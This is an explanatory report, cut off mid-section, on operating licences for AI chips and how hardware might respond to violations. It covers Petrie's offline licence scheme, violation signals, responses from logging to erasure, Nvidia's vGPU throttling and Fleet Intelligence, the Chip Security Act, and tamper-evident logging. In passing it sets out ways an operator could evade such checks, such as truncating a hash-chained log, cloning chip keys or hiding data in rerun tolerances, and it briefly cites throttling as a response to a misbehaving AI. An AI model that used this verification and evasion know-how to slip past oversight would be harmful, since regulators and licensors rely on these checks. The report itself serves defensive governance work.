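# Responding to Licence Violations on AI Chips: Logging, Alerts, Stalls and Secure Erasure

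## What is a licence for an AI chip, and what counts as a violation?

An AI accelerator is a processor built for AI computation, such as a data-centre GPU. Its licence is a cryptographically signed message that permits that specific chip to do a set amount or kind of work. When the permission runs out, the chip stops or slows down until it receives a new licence. This is separate from the export licence that a government grants for shipping the chip abroad, and a company could have one without the other.

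Operating licences are not yet standard on AI accelerators. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points to a related commercial product, Intel On Demand, under which customers buy licences to unlock certain functions of a chip. The other evidence consists mostly of published designs, simulations and experience with related products. The designs tend to describe the licence check in some detail but cover the response to a failed check only briefly. Yet a failed check may mean a breach, a fault or a mistake, and the hardware has to respond before anyone knows which.

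### Why anyone would license a chip

Theft is the simplest reason to make licences expire. A stolen accelerator is worth much less if it stops working within days. A remote off switch would not achieve this, because whoever holds a device controls what information reaches it and can block a command to stop. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, therefore regard an expiring licence as the only reliable off switch. To shut down a chip, the issuer declines to renew its licence.

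Governments worry more about smuggling. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from a Washington think tank, singles out export-control enforcement as an especially promising near-term use of on-chip mechanisms. In March 2026 US prosecutors unsealed charges against three people over servers with restricted chips. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that at least $510 million worth of servers were diverted to China within a few weeks in spring 2025, and that the defendants set up thousands of non-working dummy servers to fool inspectors. One defendant pleaded guilty in November 2026, one has pleaded not guilty and one is still at large, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026).

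Licences would have made that scheme harder, because a dummy server cannot produce a valid cryptographic reply, but they might not have stopped it. A licence is only a small file, so a front company that kept making plausible renewal requests could forward the files to chips in another country. Renewal therefore has to depend on more than a request. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests tying it to reports of the chip's activity, to the chip's location or to its compliance with limits set on it.

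Such conditions can also bind lawful owners. Under a US rule released on 16 November 2026, chips already installed in a foreign data centre can need new authorisation if the centre starts providing large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other places (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). A treaty might instead limit training. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes giving each chip a finite budget of operations, so that a training run above a certain size cannot finish without fresh approval from a regulator or treaty body.

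A developer may also want to protect a model. *CloakLM* (2026) observes that inference (running a trained model) takes place on rented accelerators and in shared data centres, so the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) often sit on somebody else's hardware. *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware*, by Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues, uses small models to test ways of making a model useless except on approved machines. Its "hard" lock scrambles the weights with a key derived from unique properties of the approved hardware. Its "soft" lock trains the model to fail outside one configuration. On a ten-category test, an image classifier with a soft lock kept 93% accuracy in the approved configuration but fell to about 10% outside it, which is no better than guessing.

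The commercial alternative is a trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated zone that keeps even the host machine from reading what runs inside. *From Models to Services* (2026) reports an overhead below 7% for most language-model queries on Nvidia's Hopper GPUs. However, *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that these environments were not built to withstand sustained attacks by highly capable adversaries.

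### The parties, in one example

Suppose that a company leases 1,000 AI chips in a data centre abroad from the firm that owns them. This company is the operator, because it runs the chips day to day. It uses them to run a model belonging to a third company, the developer, and sells access to customers. The licensor, whose signature makes a licence valid, could be a regulator, the chip's manufacturer, or several governments signing jointly.

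The custodian is the party responsible for the chips, or for the protected model and data on them, and so should be the first to hear of a problem. This literature has no standard definition of the term, so the lease would have to define it. The owner is responsible for the hardware and the developer for the weights, and their interests may differ when a check fails.

### How an offline licence works

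Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, proposes a deliberately minimal licensing scheme that might be added to chips already in use by updating their firmware, the low-level code that runs the device. The scheme is offline, meaning that the chip needs no live connection to the licensor. The operator could email the licensor a list of chips and load the licences that come back.

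Each licence is a small file with three entries: a device ID, which names the chip; a licence ID, which numbers the licence; and an allowance in clock cycles. The licensor signs the file with a private key. The chip's firmware contains the matching public key, with which the chip can recognise a genuine signature but cannot make one. After a secure boot, in which the chip confirms that its manufacturer signed the firmware, the procedure is:

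1. The chip searches its memory for a licence that passes four tests. The device ID must match the chip's own, the licence ID must be higher than any already used, the allowance must be reasonable (not negative, for example), and the signature must be genuine.
2. If no licence passes, the chip sends an error message requesting one and refuses to compute until it arrives.
3. If a licence passes, the chip securely records its ID as used and adds the allowance to a meter. Normal work can start.
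4. The meter counts down as clock cycles pass. At zero the chip halts and goes back to step 1.

Petrie's example licence allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles. The design specifies no clock speed, but at an assumed 1.7 GHz, or 1.7 × 10<sup>9</sup> cycles a second, the sum is

10<sup>15</sup> ÷ (1.7 × 10<sup>9</sup>) ≈ 588,000 seconds ≈ 6.8 days.

The leased cluster would then need about 54 licences per chip per year, or some 54,000 files. Handling them can mostly be automated, since a chip can store several and move from one to the next. Keeping a secure record of which licences have been used is harder. An operator who could wipe that record could run a chip indefinitely on one file, so Petrie suggests keeping it in eFuses, memory cells that can be changed only once. A chip may have only tens or hundreds of eFuses to spare, and if each licence used one, a hundred would last less than two years.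 A larger allowance per licence would make them last longer, but it would also let a stolen chip run for longer.

Clock cycles are a proxy for time. Petrie chose them because every AI chip can count them and the aim was only to switch chips on or off. If a licence permits serving customers but forbids training, counting cycles cannot distinguish a week of one from a week of the other.

Under Petrie's design, powering off a chip forfeits the rest of its current licence, so a restart after one day loses almost six days of use. Petrie does not specify what happens to unfinished work when the meter reaches zero. If the chip keeps the work in memory, the job can resume under the next licence, and the event is a stall. If the chip discards the work, the event is a halt, and the operator loses everything since the last saved copy. O'Gara and colleagues would also allow the chip to keep running at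 reduced capacity after the licence expires.

Petrie infers from Nvidia's public documentation that the H100 already has the security features needed for licensing, but concedes that a firmware-only scheme remains open to physical attack. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) instead proposes building the licence check into thousands of small circuits spread across the chip.

More ambitious designs add a second chip to do the checking. Petrie and colleagues propose a guarantee processor between the accelerator and the outside world. It could check the data and instructions going in and out against agreed rules, block any that break them, and sign statements about what it observed. It would be simple enough for outsiders to audit. Both chips would sit in a secure enclosure, which may be tamper-evident (it shows afterwards that someone opened it) or tamper-responsive (it acts at once).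 The response would wipe the secrets on both chips, including the signing key, and could also permanently disable the accelerator by blowing microscopic fuses. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider tamper evidence sufficient for verifying past use, but want a tamper response wherever the guarantee concerns future use. They mention a prototype based on power measurements, but the complete system was still a proposal when they wrote.

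### What a failed check can mean

A failed check is a violation signal. Any of the six main kinds of signal can be a false alarm, which is a signal not caused by a breach.

| Signal | What it shows | An innocent cause | A guilty cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expired or missing licence | The chip has no current permission | A renewal went astray, or a restart wiped the allowance | A thief or smuggler has the chip and cannot get renewals |
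| Licence for another chip | File and device do not match | A technician replaced a board or mixed up the files | Someone is trying to run many chips on one licence |
| Inconsistent meters | Two records of use disagree | A sensor is failing | Someone has interfered with the wiring to hide use |
| Failed location check | The chip has not proved that it is in a permitted place | The network is congested, or a reference server is down | Someone has moved the chip |
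| Forbidden workload | The work appears to exceed its permitted kind or amount | A permitted simulation resembles training | The operator is training a model on chips licensed only to run one |
| Physical tampering | A seal or sensor has registered an intrusion | Maintenance or heat has disturbed it | Someone is after the keys or the weights |

An expired licence is the weakest evidence of wrongdoing in the table, since it shows only that a renewal did not arrive. Other breaches are also likely to lead to expiry, because a licensor who learns of any misconduct can refuse to renew. The chip cannot distinguish a refusal from a delivery failure such as a lost email, so the licensor, who knows whether it refused, should report the reason.

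If nothing happens when the meters' readings disagree, an attacker can keep adjusting the wires until they agree. Petrie therefore concludes that a failed comparison has to trigger something destructive, such as loss of the remaining allowance. Under the example licence, a blameless operator with a faulty sensor could lose up to 6.8 days of permitted use on that chip.

The Chip Security Act, a US bill that a House committee passed in March 2026, would require location verification for advanced chips (Asianet Newsable, *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*). To check a chip's location, a reference server at a known place sends it a challenge, the chip signs a reply, and the time taken limits how far away the chip can be. Slow replies leave the location uncertain, and O'Gara and colleagues suggest that a regulator could then assume the chip is somewhere it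 isn't allowed to be. That closes a loophole, but ordinary network congestion could then look like a violation. They list reducing false positives as an open research question.

A forbidden workload is the hardest violation to establish, because the check has to interpret the work as well as measure it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls on-chip counting of arithmetic operations the most technically ambitious of the monitoring proposals, and even a perfect count would not show what the operations were for. Tamper sensors can also be wrong, although physical tampering seems easier to establish. Petrie and Aarne's design goals include keeping false positives rare for both tamper detection and workload checks.

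Some breaches produce no signal. A thief with the licensor's private key can issue licences that pass every test. An operator who extracts a chip's key can load it into a second chip at the approved address and use that chip to answer the location checks. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that their hardware cannot verify who benefits from a workload, which the November 2026 export rule depends on. If the operator of the leased cluster resold capacity to a barred customer, the licensor would have to learn of it from business records.

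### What the hardware could do about it

The possible responses, roughly from mildest to most severe:

1. Record the event in a log and let the work continue.
2. Alert the custodian, the licensor or both.
3. Preserve evidence: an encrypted copy of the data in the chip, or a short fingerprint that fixes what they were.
4. Restrict the chip to a basic set of permitted workloads.
5. Throttle the work, so that it continues at reduced speed.
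6. Stall the work, holding its state in memory so that it can resume.
7. Halt the work and lose whatever nobody has saved.
8. Erase the weights, keys and working data so that nobody can recover them.
9. Disable the chip permanently.

The idea of restriction comes from Petrie and colleagues, who compare a guaranteed minimum of permitted computing to a "bill of rights" against the licensor. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) argues that slowing a system gives people time to investigate, although it considers a misbehaving AI rather than a lapsed licence. The ranking is only rough, because a halt barely sets back a training run with a recent saved copy, while a severe throttle can ruin a live service.

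The choice of response involves three conflicting aims. Auditability means that someone can later establish what happened. Data protection means that neither attackers nor investigators obtain the model or the customers' data. Continuity means that lawful work goes on. Suppose a tamper sensor trips in the leased cluster. The developer wants the weights erased before anyone can reach them. The licensor wants the memory left intact, since it may be the only proof of what the chips were doing. The operator wants to keep serving customers, and the sensor may have tripped only because a technician was replacing a fan. Immediate erasure protects the developer but may destroy the licensor's only proof, and it interrupts the operator's service. If the chip only logs the event, service continues, but the weights stay exposed to anyone who has opened the enclosure.

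## What do vendors and laws do today about unlicensed or diverted chips?

Nvidia already slows down GPUs that lack a licence for its software, to make customers pay for it. Nvidia's tracking tool and the bill now before the US Congress are meant to locate smuggled chips and report them, but would leave them running.

### Nvidia's software licences

Cloud companies often share one GPU among several customers. Nvidia's vGPU (virtual GPU) software makes this possible by giving each virtual machine, a simulated computer on a shared server, a slice of the physical GPU or the whole of it. The edition for AI work is vGPU for Compute. A virtual machine requests a licence from a licence server when it starts, keeps it while running and returns it at shutdown. Nvidia's *Licensing* gives the current rules:

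1. Every virtual machine starts at full capability, with or without a licence.
2. After 20 minutes without one, its compute performance drops to "an idle level".
3. A virtual machine that did obtain a licence, but then loses contact with the licence server, keeps full capability for seven days by default. Customers who run their own licence server can change this period. When it ends, performance drops here too.
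4. Full capability returns as soon as the virtual machine has a valid licence.

The gap between seven days and 20 minutes makes sense, because a machine that held a licence yesterday and cannot reach the server today has probably suffered an outage. But a restart seems to cancel the benefit. The machine returns its licence when it shuts down, so if it restarts while the server is still unreachable, it would probably get only 20 minutes. Petrie's proposed chip licence has a similar weakness, because a restart forfeits the remaining allowance.

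Nvidia's vGPU products for virtual desktops and workstations lose performance in two stages when they run without a licence. According to the *Virtual GPU Client Licensing User Guide* for release 16 of the software, after 20 minutes the display is limited to 15 frames per second, and programs that use CUDA, Nvidia's platform for general computing on GPUs, slow down. After 24 hours, the display limit falls to 3 frames per second, CUDA stops working, and some applications fail to start or run correctly. A newer Nvidia guide lists both stages at the same times but does not specify how much performance drops.

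The 20-minute stage throttles performance, and the 24-hour stage comes closer to halting any computation that relies on CUDA, because a program can't continue when all its calls to the GPU fail.

Paying customers sometimes trigger these rules by accident. Nvidia's list of known faults, updated on 5 November 2026, includes licensing that fails after a driver upgrade, machines that may fail to get a licence through a proxy server, and a control panel that wrongly shows a licensed system as unlicensed. Nvidia (2025) also warns that if virtual machines lose power without shutting down properly, their licences stay checked out for seven days, which may leave none for new machines. The company's remedy is to shorten the borrowing period. These false alarms can interrupt work, but they do no permanent damage to the GPU.

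The slowdown often serves as the alert. Nvidia advises administrators to check the licence if users complain that a GPU has become slow. Administrators can also query the licence status with a command. But in some deployments Nvidia relies on the contract alone, with no enforcement in software, and the command reports the product as licensed even when the machine has never obtained a licence from the server, so a log of that status would not be evidence of payment.

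vGPU licensing is the best commercial precedent for a gradual, reversible response to a missing licence. It is a poor precedent for dealing with thieves. Nvidia enforces the rule in software on the customer's server, and only for customers who use vGPU. Someone who stole the physical GPU could run it without vGPU and never meet the licence check.

### The mining limiter of 2021

Nvidia has also tried slowing GPUs based on the kind of work they were doing. In February 2021, when cryptocurrency miners were buying up graphics cards intended for gamers, the company announced that its GeForce RTX 3060 would detect specific attributes of the Ethereum mining algorithm and cut mining speed by about half, without slowing games. Within weeks, Nvidia mistakenly released a test driver that lacked the limiter, and by May 2022 mining software had restored full speed.

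Nvidia's restriction on Ethereum mining is probably the closest a mass-market GPU has come to enforcing a ban on a particular workload. The task was fairly easy because Ethereum's mining algorithm was public and fixed, so Nvidia knew exactly what to look for. A licence that permits running a model but forbids training one would need a check that works across many programs, some of which the operator may have disguised.

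### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia has responded to smuggling with a monitoring tool called Fleet Intelligence, which has been generally available since May 2026. Early reports, such as one by TRT World, described an optional software update that customers would install themselves and that would estimate a chip's location from message delays to servers run by Nvidia. The company presented the tool mainly as a way for data centres to track the health and inventory of their GPUs.

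TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains how Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence works. A small open-source program on the server reads telemetry (routine operating measurements) from the GPUs and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. Fleet Intelligence supports the Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. On Blackwell and Vera Rubin, it also includes attestation, a signed statement from the device confirming that the parts are genuine and nobody has altered their configuration. Attestation is not included for Hopper, the generation of the widely used H100.

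On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that some overseas neoclouds, which are cloud providers specialising in AI computing, would have to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. The tool is meant to verify which chips they have and where, for audits by the US Commerce Department, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Nvidia said the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and promised to check customers' sites after delivery. Martin (2026) notes in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that the tool is free. Nvidia gave no date for the requirement and did not explain exactly how auditors would verify location. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that the company has not disclosed any penalties for providers that fail to comply.

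Fleet Intelligence can report data from a GPU, but it cannot slow or stop the GPU or erase anything. Suppose the owner of the 1,000 leased chips is required to use the tool, and one week only 940 show up in the service. The other 60 may be in a crate on the way to China, or in a server that is down for repair. Wherever they are, they will work as well as before. The gap gives auditors at most a reason to visit, and Nvidia could refuse to sell the owner more chips.

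The tool also depends on the operator's cooperation. A buyer of smuggled chips has no reason to install it, so the useful signal is when chips that used to report stop doing so. TecnoAndroid observes that the 100,000 figure indicates how widely customers have adopted the tool but does not measure how well it works against diversion.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would put checks of this kind into US law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026 (Ripon Advance, *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*). Supporters then tried to attach it to the annual defence bill. The version the House passed had no comparable restrictions on chip exports (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*), so negotiators from both chambers had to agree to add them. Senate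 Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose consent they needed, agreed on 3 December (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales to China*). Congress still had to pass the whole package.

Eastland's sources said the text changed little in negotiation, but the final version was not yet public. This account follows an earlier version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), which the bill's sponsor drafted in June as an addition to the defence bill.

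**Location verification.** Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered AI chip that goes abroad. The mechanism must make it possible to verify reliably whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a destination of concern, meaning a country under a US arms embargo or any other country the department names. It can be a periodic on-site inspection or inventory, a periodic declaration by a trusted company (usually one with US headquarters) that all the chips are accounted for, a timed challenge and reply through a reference server (a "ping" test), or another method the department accepts. The mechanism therefore need not be part of the chip.

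The *Chip Security Act* has become less strict since its introduction. The introduced version would have required every covered product to have location verification within 180 days (Office of Rep. Bill Huizenga, 2025). Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that periodic inspections need not be random, so an operator could move incriminating equipment before the inspectors arrive. The dummy servers in the alleged smuggling scheme of 2025 make this a strong objection.

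**Notifying the government.** The June text orders the Commerce Department to issue a final rule within a year, and the rule "may include" a reporting requirement. In the committee's March version, which Rehman quotes, the rule had to include one. Newspapers tend to describe a firmer duty than the June text contains. The Standard, for example, reports that chipmakers would have to tell the government if they suspect that chips have reached prohibited users.

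If the department does include this requirement, companies would have to inform the Bureau of Industry and Security, the department's export-control office, whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, even if nobody suspects a crime. They would also have to report evidence of tampering, such as attempts to fake a location.

An honest operator could easily set off such a report under the ping test. Light travels 300 km in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a reply after 10 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 3,000 km, so the chip is at most 1,500 km away and cannot be in mainland China. If congestion stretches the delay to 30 milliseconds, the limit grows to 4,500 km, which includes much of China. Even if the chip has not moved, the test can no longer rule out that it is there. Under the June text, the department must therefore allow companies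 a reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism, though the text doesn't specify a number of days.

The June text of the measure does not direct the Commerce Department to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's capability or functionality. It lists a kill switch and geofencing (making a chip work only in permitted places) as examples. It also does not direct the department to mandate a location mechanism that needs physical changes to the hardware. The text does not ban these mechanisms, so a manufacturer could still add an off switch voluntarily, although Nvidia has publicly opposed the idea. The department also keeps any other enforcement powers it has.

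The department would also have to study stronger mechanisms within two years, including ways to prevent "unauthorized use", and could later make them compulsory. An operating licence seems to fit that description, but a licence check that stopped the chip would be hard to reconcile with the clause on kill switches. Rehman calculates that stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory until about four years after the Act passes.

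The penalties apply to people and companies. A breach of the Act would count as a breach of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main US export-control law. A diverted chip would keep working while the case went through the courts.

### Whether location checks are ready

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade body to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill because it considered the requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable, according to Infobae. Industry groups had already asked Congress in July 2025 for a full review of technical feasibility before it legislated.

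Representative Bill Foster of Illinois, a co-sponsor of the bill, disputes this. He told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said in technical discussions that the company could certainly comply, though they never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Foster's account of a private conversation is weak evidence, especially since he is promoting the bill. Nvidia's plan to require some customers to use a tool that verifies where their chips are is better evidence.

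The cost looks modest too. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a successful demonstration of delay-based checks on H100 chips and cites cost estimates from researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They estimate that the firmware update might cost less than $1 million. Worldwide coverage would take 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 each per year, for a yearly total of $2.5 million to $12.5 million. The upper figure is small compared with the $510 million worth of servers in that alleged scheme.

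The demonstration and the tool that customers install voluntarily suggest that chips can be located, so the industry's objection is stronger as a warning about reliability than as a claim that location is impossible. Neither shows whether the check would catch an operator determined to cheat, or how often honest operators would fail it. The bill partly addresses this concern by requiring only feasible techniques and by accepting inspections as an alternative.

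### Foster's plan for operating licences

Infobae reports that Foster has announced a further-reaching bill, which he will introduce in 2027. It would require licences for operating advanced processors, and each chip would have to verify its licence before connecting. The bill would legally require the kind of licence that Petrie and others have designed.

Foster's bill is so far only an announcement. Checking a chip's licence only before it connects would do little harm to work in progress, because none would have started, but a chip that stayed connected could run for months after the licensor had withdrawn permission. Repeated checks would prevent that, but the bill would then have to specify what happens to a job when a check fails halfway through. Foster has yet to say who would issue the licences, or whether operators would get a grace period like the seven days that Nvidia allows its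 vGPU customers.

### Reporting or stopping

| Practice | Signal | Response | Who learns of it | Can it be reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vGPU for Compute, never licensed | No licence after 20 minutes | Throttle to an idle level | The operator, from the slowdown or a status query | Yes, at once, with a valid licence |
| vGPU for Compute, lost contact | No contact with the licence server for seven days (default) | Performance drops | The operator, in the same way | Yes, at once, with a valid licence |
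| Mining limiter (2021, defunct) | Work resembling Ethereum mining | Mining speed cut by about half | The user, from the lower speed | Yes; other work kept its full speed |
| Fleet Intelligence | Unexpected identity or location, or missing data | Report only | The operator and Nvidia; the Commerce Department in audits | Nothing to reverse on the chip |
| Chip Security Act (June 2026 text) | Failure to confirm that a chip has not been diverted; tampering | Possible duty to report; legal penalties | The Bureau of Industry and Security | The chip keeps working; a company can correct a mistaken report |
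| Foster's plan (announced) | No verified licence before connecting | Apparently, refusal to connect | Not yet specified | Presumably, with a valid licence |

Current practice favours reporting diverted chips, but stopping unpaid software or coming close to it. The difference is probably due to control over the machine. The gravity of the offence cannot explain it, since smuggling restricted chips is much more serious than failing to pay for a software licence. A vGPU customer runs Nvidia's software and wants it to keep working, so Nvidia can make performance depend on a licence and restore it within moments if it has made a mistake. A smuggler can leave the monitoring software off, so stopping the chip would require a mechanism inside it that the smuggler cannot remove. Buyers abroad may distrust such a mechanism, and Chinese regulators have already questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors.

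Nvidia and Congress prefer reporting, but this is weak evidence that it works better than making chips stop working. They chose measures that companies can introduce soon and without new hardware, and no one has compared the results of the two approaches. US authorities do intervene directly, but earlier, by refusing export licences or blocking shipments. Once a chip has left the approved data centre, a report is useful only if somebody acts on it. Acting on reports would fall largely to the Bureau of Industry and Security, whose resources Transformer describes as extremely constrained.

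## What should be logged, and who may read it?

Anyone who acts on a report of a violation must first establish what happened, perhaps weeks later and against the operator's denials. The best evidence may be a log that the chip made at the time. An event record shows that a check failed and how the chip responded. A workload log describes what the chip was computing, so it can expose the developer's trade secrets and the customers' data. The licensor could receive event records routinely, but a workload log needs much tighter rules about who may read it.

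### The event record

Petrie's licence check already uses several of the facts that an event record needs, including the device ID, the licence ID and the state of the meter. Suppose that two meters disagree on one of the 1,000 leased chips. A useful record might contain:

| Field | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 March, 14:07:31 | Lets an auditor compare the event with maintenance and network records |
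| Device ID | Chip 0417 | Identifies the chip |
| Firmware version | 5.2 | Shows whether a bad update could be the cause |
| Licence ID | 31 | Shows what the chip had permission to do |
| Meter readings | 4.1 × 10<sup>14</sup> and 4.6 × 10<sup>14</sup> cycles | Lets an auditor repeat the comparison |
| Failed check | Meters inconsistent | Separates this event from, say, an expired licence |
| Action taken | Remaining allowance cancelled, work halted | Shows what the operator lost |

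Logging the firmware version could be especially helpful for telling faults from breaches. If 600 chips fail the same check within an hour of the same update, the update probably caused the failures. If only one chip fails, a broken sensor or tampering is more likely.

Petrie's cycle meter does not track the date, so a trustworthy timestamp in the log requires a clock that the operator cannot reset. Petrie and Aarne list accurate timekeeping as a design requirement.

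The chip should sign each record to prove which device produced it, but the signature does not show that the record is accurate. O'Gara and colleagues point out that tampering with a meter could make the log of a chip's use inaccurate, and the chip would still sign the wrong figure.

Event records take up little space. If each of the 1,000 chips wrote a 500-byte record every hour, whether or not anything had gone wrong, the cluster would produce about 4.4 GB a year.

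### The workload log

A workload log of the same cluster would reach that size in about seven minutes. Petrie and Aarne estimate, very roughly, that an accelerator runs ten kernels a second (a kernel is a small program that performs one step of the computation) and that describing each one takes 1 KB. That makes 10 KB a second per chip. For 100,000 chips working together it comes to

10 KB × 100,000 = 1 GB a second, or about 86 TB a day.

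With a million chips, the log would grow by 10 GB a second, too fast for a single solid-state drive to record. The chips would have to share the storage and analysis.

These figures cover only the description of the computation. The prompts and answers that pass through a model can take up far more storage and are also the most private data. But a competitor could learn a good deal about how a model is built and trained from a list of kernels alone.

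Some rules need much less detail. To enforce a limit on the operations used to train a model, the chips could exchange running totals instead of a full history. Petrie and Aarne calculate that a list of totals for a million sources would occupy about 30 MB.

In 2025 Petrie and Aarne named two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, that were building something like workload logs: credible records of how a model was trained. EQTY's method uses keys held in the processors to attest to the software present at the start and the code and data loaded later. It could show how the developer used the hardware in a logged session, but it would not stop the developer from running other software without the log.

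### How a hash chain reveals changes

The operator physically controls the chips and probably the disks that hold the log. An operator who had violated the licence would want to edit the log. The usual defence is a hash chain.

A hash function turns any amount of data into a short fingerprint, typically 32 bytes long. Changing a single character produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly find other data that give the same one. In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. Here is a chain of three, with the hashes shortened to four characters:

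| Entry | Event | Previous hash | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Licence 31 accepted | 0000 | a91f |
| 2 | Meters inconsistent, allowance cancelled | a91f | 07c3 |
| 3 | Licence 32 accepted | 07c3 | 5e2d |

Each time the chip adds an entry, it signs the latest hash, which is now 5e2d. Suppose the operator wants to hide the problem with the meters:

1. If the operator rewrites entry 2 as a routine restart, its hash changes and no longer matches the 07c3 in entry 3. Correcting entry 3 would change its hash too, and the operator cannot forge the chip's signature on the new one.
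2. If the operator deletes entry 2, entry 3 still refers to 07c3, but the entry now before it has the hash a91f.
3. If the operator deletes entries 2 and 3 and presents entry 1 with the signature that the chip made at that time, everything matches.

The third trick works because any shortened version of a valid chain is also valid, as *BioFirewall* (2026), a proposal for screening AI-assisted genome design, explains. To catch it, the auditor needs the latest hash and the number of entries from a source the operator does not control. The chip could sign both and include them in every licence renewal request, so the licensor would know that the log had three entries and ended in 5e2d. Under the example licence, the operator could then cut off at most about a week of recent entries without detection.

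*Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) identifies this weakness in an earlier logging system for ordinary servers. That system stored its integrity tags unencrypted beside the log, so an intruder could delete the newest entries and put an old tag back. The paper's own system, Nitro, encrypts its stored tags. It also replaces the signing key after every entry, so an intruder who seizes the machine cannot re-sign earlier entries.

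Nitro assumes that the intruder arrives after logging has begun. The operator of a licensed chip is there from the start, so the chip always has to keep its key out of the operator's reach. It should also sign each log entry before any software the operator controls can access the entry. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) notes that CloudTrail, Amazon's cloud audit service, can show whether logs have changed but requires users to trust Amazon. That doesn't help if Amazon is a party to the dispute. An accelerator log that only the operator controls would have the same problem.

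An unbroken chain proves only that nobody has changed the entries since the chip signed them. It cannot reveal an event the chip never recorded, perhaps because a sensor missed it or somebody had disabled the logging. Routine hourly entries would help, since a gap would at least show when the log had stopped. Overload can also cause gaps. When Zhao and colleagues put existing logging systems under heavy load, the systems lost between 31% and 98% of their entries, while another system, Nitro, lost almost none. Event records are too small and infrequent to cause much strain, but a workload log could easily overload the system.

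### Random snapshots of memory

An operator who trains a forbidden model may never fail a licence check. To find such a breach, an auditor needs evidence of the work itself. Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a way to collect it without sending the work to the auditor:

1. At random moments, the chip's firmware copies what is in memory, including the model's weights.
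2. The chip computes a hash of the copy. It stores the hash in secure memory, or signs it and sends it to a server.
3. The chip's owner keeps the copy itself.
4. In an audit, the owner hands over the copy, and the auditor confirms that it matches the hash.
5. The owner also supplies the code and training data that explain how the model got from one snapshot to the next.

The hash is a commitment that reveals almost nothing about the weights but prevents the owner from substituting a different model later. The timing has to be random because an operator who knew when the next snapshot was due could load innocent work just beforehand. Each snapshot briefly interrupts the chip, so taking them more often slows it down more. However, the auditor needs only a few snapshots to catch a large training run, because it occupies many chips for weeks.

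The audit is still intrusive, because the owner must eventually reveal the weights, code and data for the snapshots under examination. Petrie and Aarne add that skilled engineers might need a lot of time to make sure that nobody has disguised a forbidden workload, especially if developers use very different model designs.

### Committing to network traffic

A later design moves the hashing off the chip. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose putting a network tap, which copies passing traffic, on every cable between the data centre and the outside world. The tap hashes the traffic and sends the auditor only the hashes. An optical splitter gives the operator a copy of the signal to the auditor, so the operator can check that the tap sends nothing else. The operator stores the original data.

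Later the auditor picks some of the hashes at random. For each one, the operator must send the matching data to a secure facility, which reruns the computation and checks that it produces the same traffic. The auditor learns the result without seeing the data. An operator who secretly used the chips for something else would have to explain traffic that the declared work did not produce, or find a way to get the results out without using the cables.

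This design could suit chips that are already installed, because neither party has to trust the accelerators. But it has only been simulated in software, and it depends on data having no other way out of the building. It would also miss forbidden work whose results stayed inside. Taps between the chips could detect more, but they would have to keep up with much heavier traffic. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), a November survey, still treats that as an open problem.

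Hashes can also reveal the messages they were computed from. Chatbots often send their answers one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. There are about 200,000 possible tokens, so an auditor could hash every one in advance and look up the logged hashes to recover the answer. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one specialised chip could work out any meaningful sequence of fewer than seven tokens within a month. They propose putting at least ten tokens in each message, or hashing many messages together.

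An honest operator must also be able to reproduce the original work. Running the same prompt twice can give different answers, because the software picks words at random or adds numbers in a different order. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) recommends recording the random seeds, rerunning whole batches of requests rather than single ones, and using integer arithmetic. If the facility tolerates small differences, a dishonest operator can hide data in them. In Cankaya and colleagues' worst case, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs could smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days.

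### How many checks are enough?

Random sampling makes both schemes practical. Suppose the leased cluster commits to a separate log for each hour on each chip, or 720,000 logs in a 30-day month. If ten chips do forbidden work all month, they account for 1% of those logs.

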